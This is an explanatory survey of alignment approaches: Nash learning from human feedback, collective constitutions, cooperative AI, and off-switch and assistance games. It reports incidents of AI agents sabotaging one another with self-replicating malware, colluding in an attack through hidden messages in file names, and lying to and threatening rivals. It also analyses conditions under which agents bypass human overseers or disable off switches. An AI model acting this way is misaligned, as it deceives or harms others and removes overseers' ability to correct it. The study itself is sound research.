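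Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that ordinary alignment training works against the distributional form. They compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, using a distance that is zero when the two sets of answers have the same proportions. For American respondents, the distance was 0.37 with the basic version of Llama 2 13B and 0.53 with the version that had alignment training. For Google's Gemma, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance rose in nearly all their comparisons.

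The Overton form may be easier to achieve. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that it is compatible with current training, since longer answers typically include a few perspectives. An earlier system produced such answers by using one model to merge the outputs of several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to produce them directly.

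The clinic's agent can explain every reasonable view of who should give up an appointment, but it still needs a way to decide whose appointment to move. Giving each group its own system doesn't solve the problem either. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems with different goals may conflict, and think it might be best to avoid creating them where possible.

### Nash learning from human feedback

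Now suppose the clinic consults three groups of equal size about the same three rules. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a cycle of this kind as an example of preferences that a reward model can't express.

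To match these preferences, rule A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a gap of 0.69 points. If A is 0.69 above B and B is 0.69 above C, then A is 1.39 above C, and the formula predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when in fact 33% do. The best fit gives all three rules the same score, as if people had no preferences among them.

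A small change in group sizes would also break this tie. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, A scores slightly higher than the rest. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, training would then produce a model that always recommends A, even though 66% of people prefer C.

Munos and colleagues keep the comparisons and drop the score. They train a preference model, which takes two answers at once and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. For the three equal groups, a perfect preference model would give these figures for the chance that people prefer the row to the column:

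| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

They then treat training as a game between two policies. Each gives an answer, and its payoff is the chance that a random person prefers its answer to the other's. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

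P(π ≻ π′) is the average chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. No opponent can beat π* more than half the time, so if both players use π*, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a policy recommends A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, which add up to 1. An opponent that always recommends A wins with probability

a/2 + 2b/3 + c/3 = 1/2 + (b − c)/6

This is at most a half only if b ≤ c. The same calculation gives c ≤ a for an opponent that always recommends B, and a ≤ b for one that always recommends C. So a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ a, which means all three are equal and the solution is to recommend each rule one third of the time. An opponent that mixes its answers can do no better, because its result is an average of the results for these three opponents.

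The mixture is also stable. When the groups are 34%, 33% and 33%, the probabilities become 34%, 32% and 34%, whereas the reward model would switch to A. Social choice theorists have long called this solution a maximal lottery. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues add that it has the best possible worst-case guarantee on welfare among methods that use only anonymous comparisons.

Nobody can write out such a table for every answer a language model might give, so training approximates the equilibrium through self-play. The language model and an opponent answer the same prompt, and the preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the language model's answer. Training makes that answer more likely if the chance is above a half and less likely if it is below. As in RLHF, training also penalizes drifting from the starting model.

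The simplest opponent is the current model, but training against it can go round the cycle. A model that mostly recommends A shifts to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and then back to A. An algorithm called Nash-MD instead uses a blend of the current model and the starting model as the opponent. Munos and colleagues prove that this converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, though their proof covers only policies small enough to store as a table of probabilities, not neural networks. After T steps, the KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty.

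They also tried the method on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. It preferred the best Nash-MD model to an RLHF model about 60% of the time, while a model trained by plain self-play did about as well as the RLHF model. The team said the experiment was not meant to show that either method was better, since Nash-MD relied on a preference model and RLHF on a reward model, and the two may have differed in quality. Because the only judge was a language model, the results also can't show whether the method serves people who disagree.

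Nash learning solves the problem of cycles, but it doesn't protect minorities. If one answer beats every other by even a small majority, the equilibrium without a penalty is to give that answer every time, so the 27% who firmly prefer B to A still get nothing. Mixing answers may also be the wrong response to a cycle. A chatbot that varies its advice does little harm, but a clinic that moves one patient for being the least ill and the next for having booked last will struggle to explain its decisions to either.

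### Asking the public

Two projects have tried to obtain a collective answer from real people. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the first in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's.

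Polis, which groups people by how they vote, found two clusters of opinion. The team kept statements that had support in both, merged similar ones and turned them into a constitution. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The team then trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

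This shows that a company can train a competitive model on rules the public wrote. It offers less evidence about how to settle disagreement, because the team left out statements on which the clusters split, including some about whether the common good should come before individual liberty. Requiring support in both clusters is a voting rule that gives each cluster a veto. On questions that deeply divide people, the constitution gives no guidance, so the model's behaviour depends on something else.

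The second project, the Habermas Machine, started with disagreements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote down an opinion on political questions. A language model drafted many group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show the group. The members then ranked these drafts and criticised the winner, and the machine wrote a revised version. This is close to the simulated election that Conitzer and colleagues propose, except that real people make the final choice.

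More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the discussion. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, and professionals might have done better. The researchers acknowledged that the machine can't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Participants also gave their reasons to the machine and never spoke to one another. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, thought that agreement gets its authority from people giving each other reasons. A group that agrees on a statement may also still disagree about a decision. For example, it can endorse a paragraph about balancing need and waiting time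 without agreeing on which patient to move.

### Who decides what is fair

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling give the philosophical argument for this approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They object to two common accounts of alignment, that an AI system should follow its user's intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several people. At the clinic, for example, helping one patient may mean harming another. Both accounts also lack adequate justification. People who have to live with a system's decisions are owed reasons they could accept, and no single moral theory can supply those reasons in a society where people disagree about what is valuable. But they might still accept principles that came from a fair process, so Gabriel and Keeling conclude that developers should align AI systems with those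 principles.

One objection is that people disagree about fairness too. One patient may think everyone at the clinic should have an equal vote on the rule. Another may want more weight for the chronically ill, who have the most at stake, or for nurses, who know what a delay can do. Conitzer and colleagues note that democratic elections usually give every vote the same weight, but leave open whether AI feedback should do the same, since some annotators have more expertise. Much of the political dispute is about who the parties are, how much weight each gets and which preferences are admissible, and Zhong and colleagues assume that somebody else has already settled these questions.

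Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective decisions at every stage of development, beginning with whether to build the system at all. They recognise that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and argue that these weights should themselves be decided democratically, perhaps by a council that deliberates with advice from experts. Someone would then have to choose the council's members, and people could dispute that choice too.

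This regress is a problem for the hope that a fair process will end the argument, but less of a problem for the more modest claim that an open rule is better than a hidden one. Elections rest on disputed choices about districts and voting ages, and losers mostly accept the results anyway, partly because they know the rules and can campaign to change them. People whose preferences are combined in a reward model by a hidden rule don't know the rule and can't campaign to change it. Researchers could test whether people would accept losing under an open rule by asking those whose views lost if they would still abide by the result. A rise in average agreement, like the one the Habermas Machine produced, doesn't show whether the losing side would do so.

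## The view that cooperation among AI systems is a separate problem

Suppose the clinic's patients have agreed on a rule for moving appointments, and developers have trained each patient's agent to pursue what that patient wants. Researchers in cooperative AI think the agents could still do badly as a group. The result for each patient depends on what all the agents do, and training one agent well doesn't determine what the others do.

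Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish vertical from horizontal coordination in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. In a vertical problem, one party's wishes come first, as when a patient instructs an agent. In a horizontal problem, several principals' wishes count, as when two patients want the same appointment slot. Alignment research deals mainly with vertical problems, and cooperative AI with horizontal ones.

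The cooperative AI programme takes agents' preferences as given, so it has no method of its own for making an agent want what its patient wants. Agents with bad goals could also use cooperative skills to pursue those goals more effectively. The programme is meant to add an account of bargaining, trust, honest communication and promises between parties whose goals differ. Dafoe and colleagues think alignment researchers have given these subjects less attention because the subjects matter little once a human and a machine share a goal.

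They also thought that AI research had spent too much effort on games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Such games are unusual. In the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the four outcomes, the players have some interest in common.

### Four capacities

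Dafoe and colleagues identify four capacities that cooperation requires and illustrate them with self-driving cars. One is understanding, the ability to predict what others will do, often by working out what they want and believe. For instance, a car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car.

Communication lets a car warn the cars behind it about debris on the road. Communication works best when the parties' interests agree. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce that it will drive straight, but the other has good reason to pretend not to hear.

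A car crossing several lanes of heavy traffic needs commitment, the ability to make a believable promise or threat. Another driver will make room only if sure that the car will keep moving and not stay in the gap. Commitment can also solve the clinic's prisoner's dilemma, which talk alone could not. Suppose one agent can bind itself to be honest if the other is honest and to exaggerate if the other exaggerates. The other agent then has a reason to be honest, because honesty gets its patient 3 and exaggeration only 1.

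Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that support the other capacities. The convention of driving on one side of the road is an institution, and so is a congestion charge. A navigation app could become one too if it spread drivers across routes so that all of them were better off and each had a reason to follow its advice.

### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways that interactions among AI systems can go wrong. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that have the same goal. For example, two self-driving cars that meet head-on both have the goal of avoiding a crash, but they will still collide if their different makers programmed one to swerve to its left and the other to its right.

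Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Will Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same code and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how the company's agents had coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face, by passing hidden messages through file names in a software repository. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it. OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for these evaluations, so the incident is poor evidence of how often agents would collude under normal safeguards.

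Hammond and colleagues criticise developers for testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon have to deal with one another. Testing for only one kind of failure would not be enough, because a remedy for one can make another more likely. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents, which contributed to the attack. Training can also make agents too combative. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and gave it some business-specific training, Claude began to lie to and threaten rivals in a simulated business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training.

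### Nearly aligned agents and a terrible equilibrium

The programme's central argument is that agents can be almost perfectly aligned with people and still produce the worst possible result. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows this with a game in which two agents provide a service together. At the clinic, one agent might take down a patient's symptoms while the other checks them against medical records. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The overall quality, q, is the lower of the two, because the service is only as good as its weaker part.

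People care only about q. The agents care about it too, but each also prefers to do less than the other, perhaps because its training rewarded saving effort. An agent's payoff is q + 4 if its quality is lower than the other's, q + 2 if the two are equal, and q if its quality is higher. When both choose 7, people get the best possible service and each agent gets 9. The table shows an agent's payoff for matching its partner's quality or choosing a quality one lower.

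| Partner's quality | Payoff for matching | Payoff for going one lower |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | not possible |

Both agents start at quality 7. One drops to 6 and gets 10 points. Its partner, now getting 6 points, drops to 5 and gets 9. The first agent then drops to 4, the partner to 3, and so on until both choose 0. Each then gets 2 points, and neither changes its choice because an agent that raised its quality alone would get 0.

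If both agents choose the same quality above 0, either gains by going one lower. If they choose different qualities, the agent with the higher one gains 2 points by dropping to match the other. The only equilibrium is therefore a service of quality 0, although people and both agents would all prefer 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would end up there if each agent considers only its own payoff.

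A bonus of 4 on a scale of 0 to 7 is a substantial misalignment, but a much smaller bonus can have the same effect if the steps are finer. An agent that undercuts by one step loses that step in quality but gets the whole bonus instead of half, so undercutting benefits it whenever the bonus is more than twice the step. With steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 is enough to bring the service down from 7 to 0. If the bonus is less than twice the step, neither agent gains by undercutting, and both choosing 7 is an equilibrium.

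The game proves that near-perfect alignment can fail in this way, but not that it often will. Having today's models play such games wouldn't settle how common these failures will be, either. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It proposes studying specific properties of agents instead.

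### What the group should aim for

For a single agent, reaching equilibrium means doing as well as possible. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains how, with several agents, an equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma like the clinic's, the equilibrium gives the two players a total of 2, while cooperation gives them 6. A designer who only wants the agents to reach equilibrium has chosen the lower total, perhaps without realising it.

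Telling the agents to maximise the total instead creates a different problem, which follows from a result in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). An agent can rank every outcome exactly as its principal does and still distort the group's total. Suppose one deal is worth 3 to the first patient and nothing to the second, while another is worth nothing to the first and 5 to the second. The second deal has the higher total. But if the first agent scores every deal at twice its value to the patient, the first deal counts as 6 and the agents choose it. Testing the first agent alone wouldn't reveal the error, because doubling every score doesn't change its choices.

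Agents may also disagree about what a fair deal is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) compares several standards that bargaining agents could use. Suppose two agents can choose among three deals, worth 12 and 1, 8 and 4, or 5 and 5 to their respective patients, who get nothing without a deal. Maximising the sum of the two values favours the first deal, maximising their product favours the second, and maximising the smaller value favours the third. Two agents that sincerely want a fair deal could therefore each hold out for a different one and leave their patients with nothing.

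### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

People also need to be able to stop an agent that is about to do something harmful, and an agent that lets them is called corrigible. An agent that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to wait for a person's decision, because the person may block a bad plan. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that adding a second agent can remove this reason.

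One example is a firm with two possible advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the marketing manager to decide, or scrap it. Both agents and the manager want the firm to make money. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other agent's to lose 0.48, but is uncertain about both, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the other campaign is ruled out, an agent expects a profit of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits.

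If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would earn on its own. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with the first agent's estimate first. It omits the option of scrapping a campaign because the agent that controls the campaign always does better by waiting or launching.

| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
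|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, the first agent can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. The second agent then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The first agent doesn't switch back, because it now expects −0.18 from waiting. Both agents override the manager, and both expect a worse result than if they had waited. If an agent waits, the manager can choose to run the other campaign alone, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Launching removes that option.

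An agent whose beliefs follow a normal distribution waits only if its expected profit is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where σ is the standard deviation and β measures how error-prone the manager is. In the example both equal 1, so the limit is 0.5 and an agent that expects 0.48 is just within it. When the other agent launches, the same test applies to the difference that the agent's own launch would make. For the first agent, this difference is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit falls to 0.16, which is below the mean, so the agent launches.

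Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the campaigns' profits add up, as they might if each campaign had its own budget. The other campaign then contributes the same amount whatever the first agent does, so it doesn't affect that agent's choice, and agents that would wait alone also wait together. Even a small interaction between the campaigns' profits can be enough to change this. An agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign will wait, but if running both campaigns adds 0.15, it expects its launch to contribute 0.55 and goes ahead.

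The advertising example is close to the limit, though the team reports the same failure under several other ways of combining profits. The result also depends on the manager's mistakes, because waiting would never be worse than launching if the agents trusted the manager never to err. The model is also restricted to agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate and don't learn from each other.

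Communication could help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, two nations' AI systems face a cyber crisis. Each gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act, and both outcomes are equilibria. A system acts only because it expects the other to act, so a credible signal from one that it will wait could be enough to get both to wait. Designers may also be able to build in some deference to humans. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) shows that designers can induce deference in particular cases by giving agents suitable uncertainty about the game and about how rational the human is.

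### Contracts, mediators and other remedies

A simple contract fixes the service-quality game by requiring the agent that provides lower quality to pay the other 3 points. An agent that undercuts a partner at 7 now gets 6 + 4 − 3 = 7, while matching the partner still gives it 9. If both agents are at 0, an agent that raises its quality gets 3 instead of 2. Choosing 7 is now at least as good as any other choice, whatever the partner does. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose 7, so neither has to pay.

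The size of the payment matters. A payment between 1 and 2 points stops the undercutting but doesn't reward an agent for improving first. Every pair of equal qualities is then an equilibrium, including 0 and 0, so the agents could stay at the lowest quality.

Both agents have good reason to sign because the contract raises their payoffs from 2 to 9. This supports the view that faithful, capable assistants will find such deals by themselves. But making the contract work is harder than writing it. Somebody has to measure the quality of each agent's work and make the worse one pay, and the agents have to care about the payment. At the clinic, finding out how carefully an agent checked a patient's records might mean checking them all again.

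Dafoe and colleagues also discuss mediators, trusted third parties to whom agents can hand over a decision. In the clinic's prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could describe both patients honestly if both agents use it, and exaggerate for its one client if only one does. Each patient gets 3 if both agents use the mediator, while an agent that stays out when the other uses it gets its patient at most 1. When both use it, the mediator doesn't have to exaggerate, but a clinic may still not want to employ one that is prepared to lie.

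Repeated meetings can make honesty worthwhile without a third party. Suppose the same two agents meet again with probability γ after each meeting, and each is honest until the other exaggerates, then exaggerates forever. Honesty has an expected total value of 3/(1 − γ). Exaggerating gives 5 now and 1 at each later meeting, for an expected total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Honesty is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more.

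Reputation extends cooperation to agents that may never meet again, as long as other agents learn of bad behaviour. However, Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model of cooperation on a social network in which a gradual change in conditions could suddenly cause everyone to stop cooperating.

Some remedies suit software better than people. Two agents that can read and run each other's code could both use the same kind of program. It cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and all the others then copy it. Both programs always cooperate, and neither side can gain by switching to a different program. This works only if each side can be sure the code it has read is the code the other will use.

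Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that people or agents serve the group by pursuing their own interests. Two such rules are to take the median of annotators' ratings and to penalise exaggerated symptoms.

All these tools can also do harm. An agent that understands others well can exploit them, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense, for example by fixing prices. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will still do more good than harm, because rivals' gains in coercive power tend to cancel out while gains in cooperation add up. This depends on the gains being widely shared, which a company that buys the best negotiating agent may not want.

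### Neither solvable nor sufficient?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) goes further than most of the cooperative AI programme. Großmann first argues that alignment has no well-defined target, because people's values conflict and change, and AI systems may change them. Großmann thinks Gabriel and Keeling's fair process only moves the problem, since someone still has to define that process.

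Großmann argues that even with an agreed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a system will meet it. Checking an alignment property over every possible input is computationally intractable for some neural networks, and for systems that can run any program, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the property holds. Monitoring can miss harm, and training relies on imperfect measures of what people want.

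Finally, Großmann argues that aligned systems can still cause harm together or through their effects on society. For example, an AI system might explain an unfamiliar computer system to a small group of hackers, interpret its logs and help them adapt some code. Each piece of help might be acceptable alone, but together they could enable an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned. Aligning whole groups of agents wouldn't solve the problem, because those groups would still interact with people, institutions and other groups.

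The best reply is that alignment can be very useful without a universal guarantee. The results about computation concern the hardest cases, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions. Großmann also says that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned as a group. But Agrawal and colleagues proved that corrigibility carries over to the group when payoffs are additive, and the contract in the service game restores the good outcome. Designers can look for such conditions and try to build systems that meet them.

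These repairs also depend heavily on alignment. The contract succeeds because both agents value good service. If they valued poor service as much as people value good service, the same contract would let the quality stay at 0. Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control and concedes that none of the studies cited on harmful groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

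The reply is weaker against Großmann's point about scale. Contracts and penalties work by changing which actions are usually worthwhile, and they leave time for someone to notice a breach. But they offer little protection against a rare failure that spreads to many systems before anyone can respond.

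## The view that human and machine are players in one cooperative game

A booking agent can start with a mistaken idea of what its patient wants. Neither a fair vote on the clinic's rules nor a contract between agents corrects that mistake. Supporters of assistance games want the agent to remain unsure of the goal while it works, which would give it a reason to watch what the patient does, ask questions and let the patient stop it.

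The standard version of this view comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning is an older method for inferring what reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. It has two faults. The first is that a machine that watches a person make coffee every morning might start pursuing coffee for itself, but this is easy to fix by giving the machine the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as if the machine weren't there. Someone who wants help with the coffee would do better to explain the steps and show the machine where the spare supplies are.

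### Why the human may teach

The game has two players, a human and a robot, which can be any machine. At each step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and both start out knowing how likely each possible θ is, but only the human knows the actual θ. The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even without being instructed to, because doing so raises their shared reward.

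Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this would conclude only that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It would act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot concludes that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

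Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ. One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, so the human does better by making one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

The team also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher visited the other good places too, and the robot did better by every measure the team used.

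### The contrast with RLHF

RLHF separates collecting feedback from acting, and the user who later types a request has usually had no part in the training. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out two consequences. Annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so training can reward deception. Annotators also judge one reply at a time, so training gives a model little incentive to ask a clarifying question that would only help later.

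In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing by fooling the human, because the reward depends on the human's goal and not on their opinion of the result. A question can also be worth asking even if the answer only helps several turns later. In a real training run, however, some person or model still has to score how well the machine served the goal.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine can act at once, shut itself down, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide.

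Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, but the machine doesn't. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the machine waits, the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is better only because the human's decision depends on the action's value. If the machine were shut down at random instead, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

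The advantage of waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. With a 10% error rate, this is 4.6. With an error rate of about 43%, it is zero, and the machine would do equally well by shutting itself down.

It also shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. The table keeps the same payoffs but changes the probability that the action is good.

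| Chance the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who never errs | Advantage over the best alternative | Human error rate that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A machine that is 99% sure will therefore bypass a human who errs 5% of the time, which is the right choice if the machine's confidence is justified but dangerous otherwise.

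Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which this probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because the human's corrections aren't random, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the corrections were random. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the loss exceeds the gain, since the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler would press the switch for no good reason.

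Designers can't solve this just by making the machine less certain. In the team's simulations, a machine that was less certain than its evidence warranted deferred more but was less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, arguing that the original assumptions are usually unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, considered several kinds of imperfect human reasoning and confirmed that a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The table shows that uncertainty isn't always enough.

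In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the machine can learn about the goal only from the human's decision. They also acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. A more basic difficulty, raised in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve the human's interests. A machine with some other goal gains nothing by waiting for the human's opinion of that goal. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a machine will try to serve the human's interests.

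### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used the video game Minecraft to build one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it. The assistant can't see the plan and has to work out from the person's actions which blocks to add or remove. Each correct placement or removal earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

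A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

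The team then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's products. One predicted what a person would do next, much as code-completion tools do. The other had extra training to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of RLHF. These two built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The simulated person in this test needed 245 actions alone, about 240 with either of these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

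In a separate study, sixteen people did a practice round and then built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the imitator of human assistants, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone broke one or two misplaced ones.

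The experiment doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the team didn't run the full RLHF method. Over half of an assistant's actions are movements, and an annotator can't easily say whether a step left is better than a step up. The researchers could also score the assistant exactly against the house plan, but a request for advice has no exact score. For language models, they plan to have one model play a user with a written task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. The judge would know the task, so the assistant wouldn't be rewarded for fooling the user, though it could still be rewarded for fooling the judge.

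### Deciding when to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents without further training. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates how the user would answer a question and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble.

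Suppose a clinic's agent is 70% sure that a patient means Tuesday and 30% sure they mean Thursday. Booking the right day is worth 10 points and booking the wrong day is worth 0. Booking Tuesday now is worth 7 points on average, and asking first is worth 10 minus a penalty for asking, so the agent should ask if the penalty is less than 3. But suppose the patient can correct a wrong booking, and a corrected booking is worth 9. Booking Tuesday now is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so the agent should ask only if the penalty is less than 0.3.

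On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a version that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when set to reason for longer, so longer reasoning doesn't by itself make a model check what the user wants. Language models simulated all the users in these tests.

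### Several people with different goals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extended the framework to a machine that serves several people. The machine tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person cares only about their own. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and people may have a reason to mislead the machine.

Suppose two doctors each run their own calendar for a week while an agent watches. The agent then manages both calendars using the average of what it saw. One doctor wants to keep 2 slots a day free for emergencies, and the other wants 6. If both follow their preferences, the agent will keep 4 free. But if the second doctor keeps 10 free that week, the average is 6, exactly what that doctor wants. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find misleading behaviour of this kind for a common family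 of learning methods. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that strategic behaviour can benefit someone under every method except those that consider just two outcomes, those that let one person decide, and random mixtures of the two.

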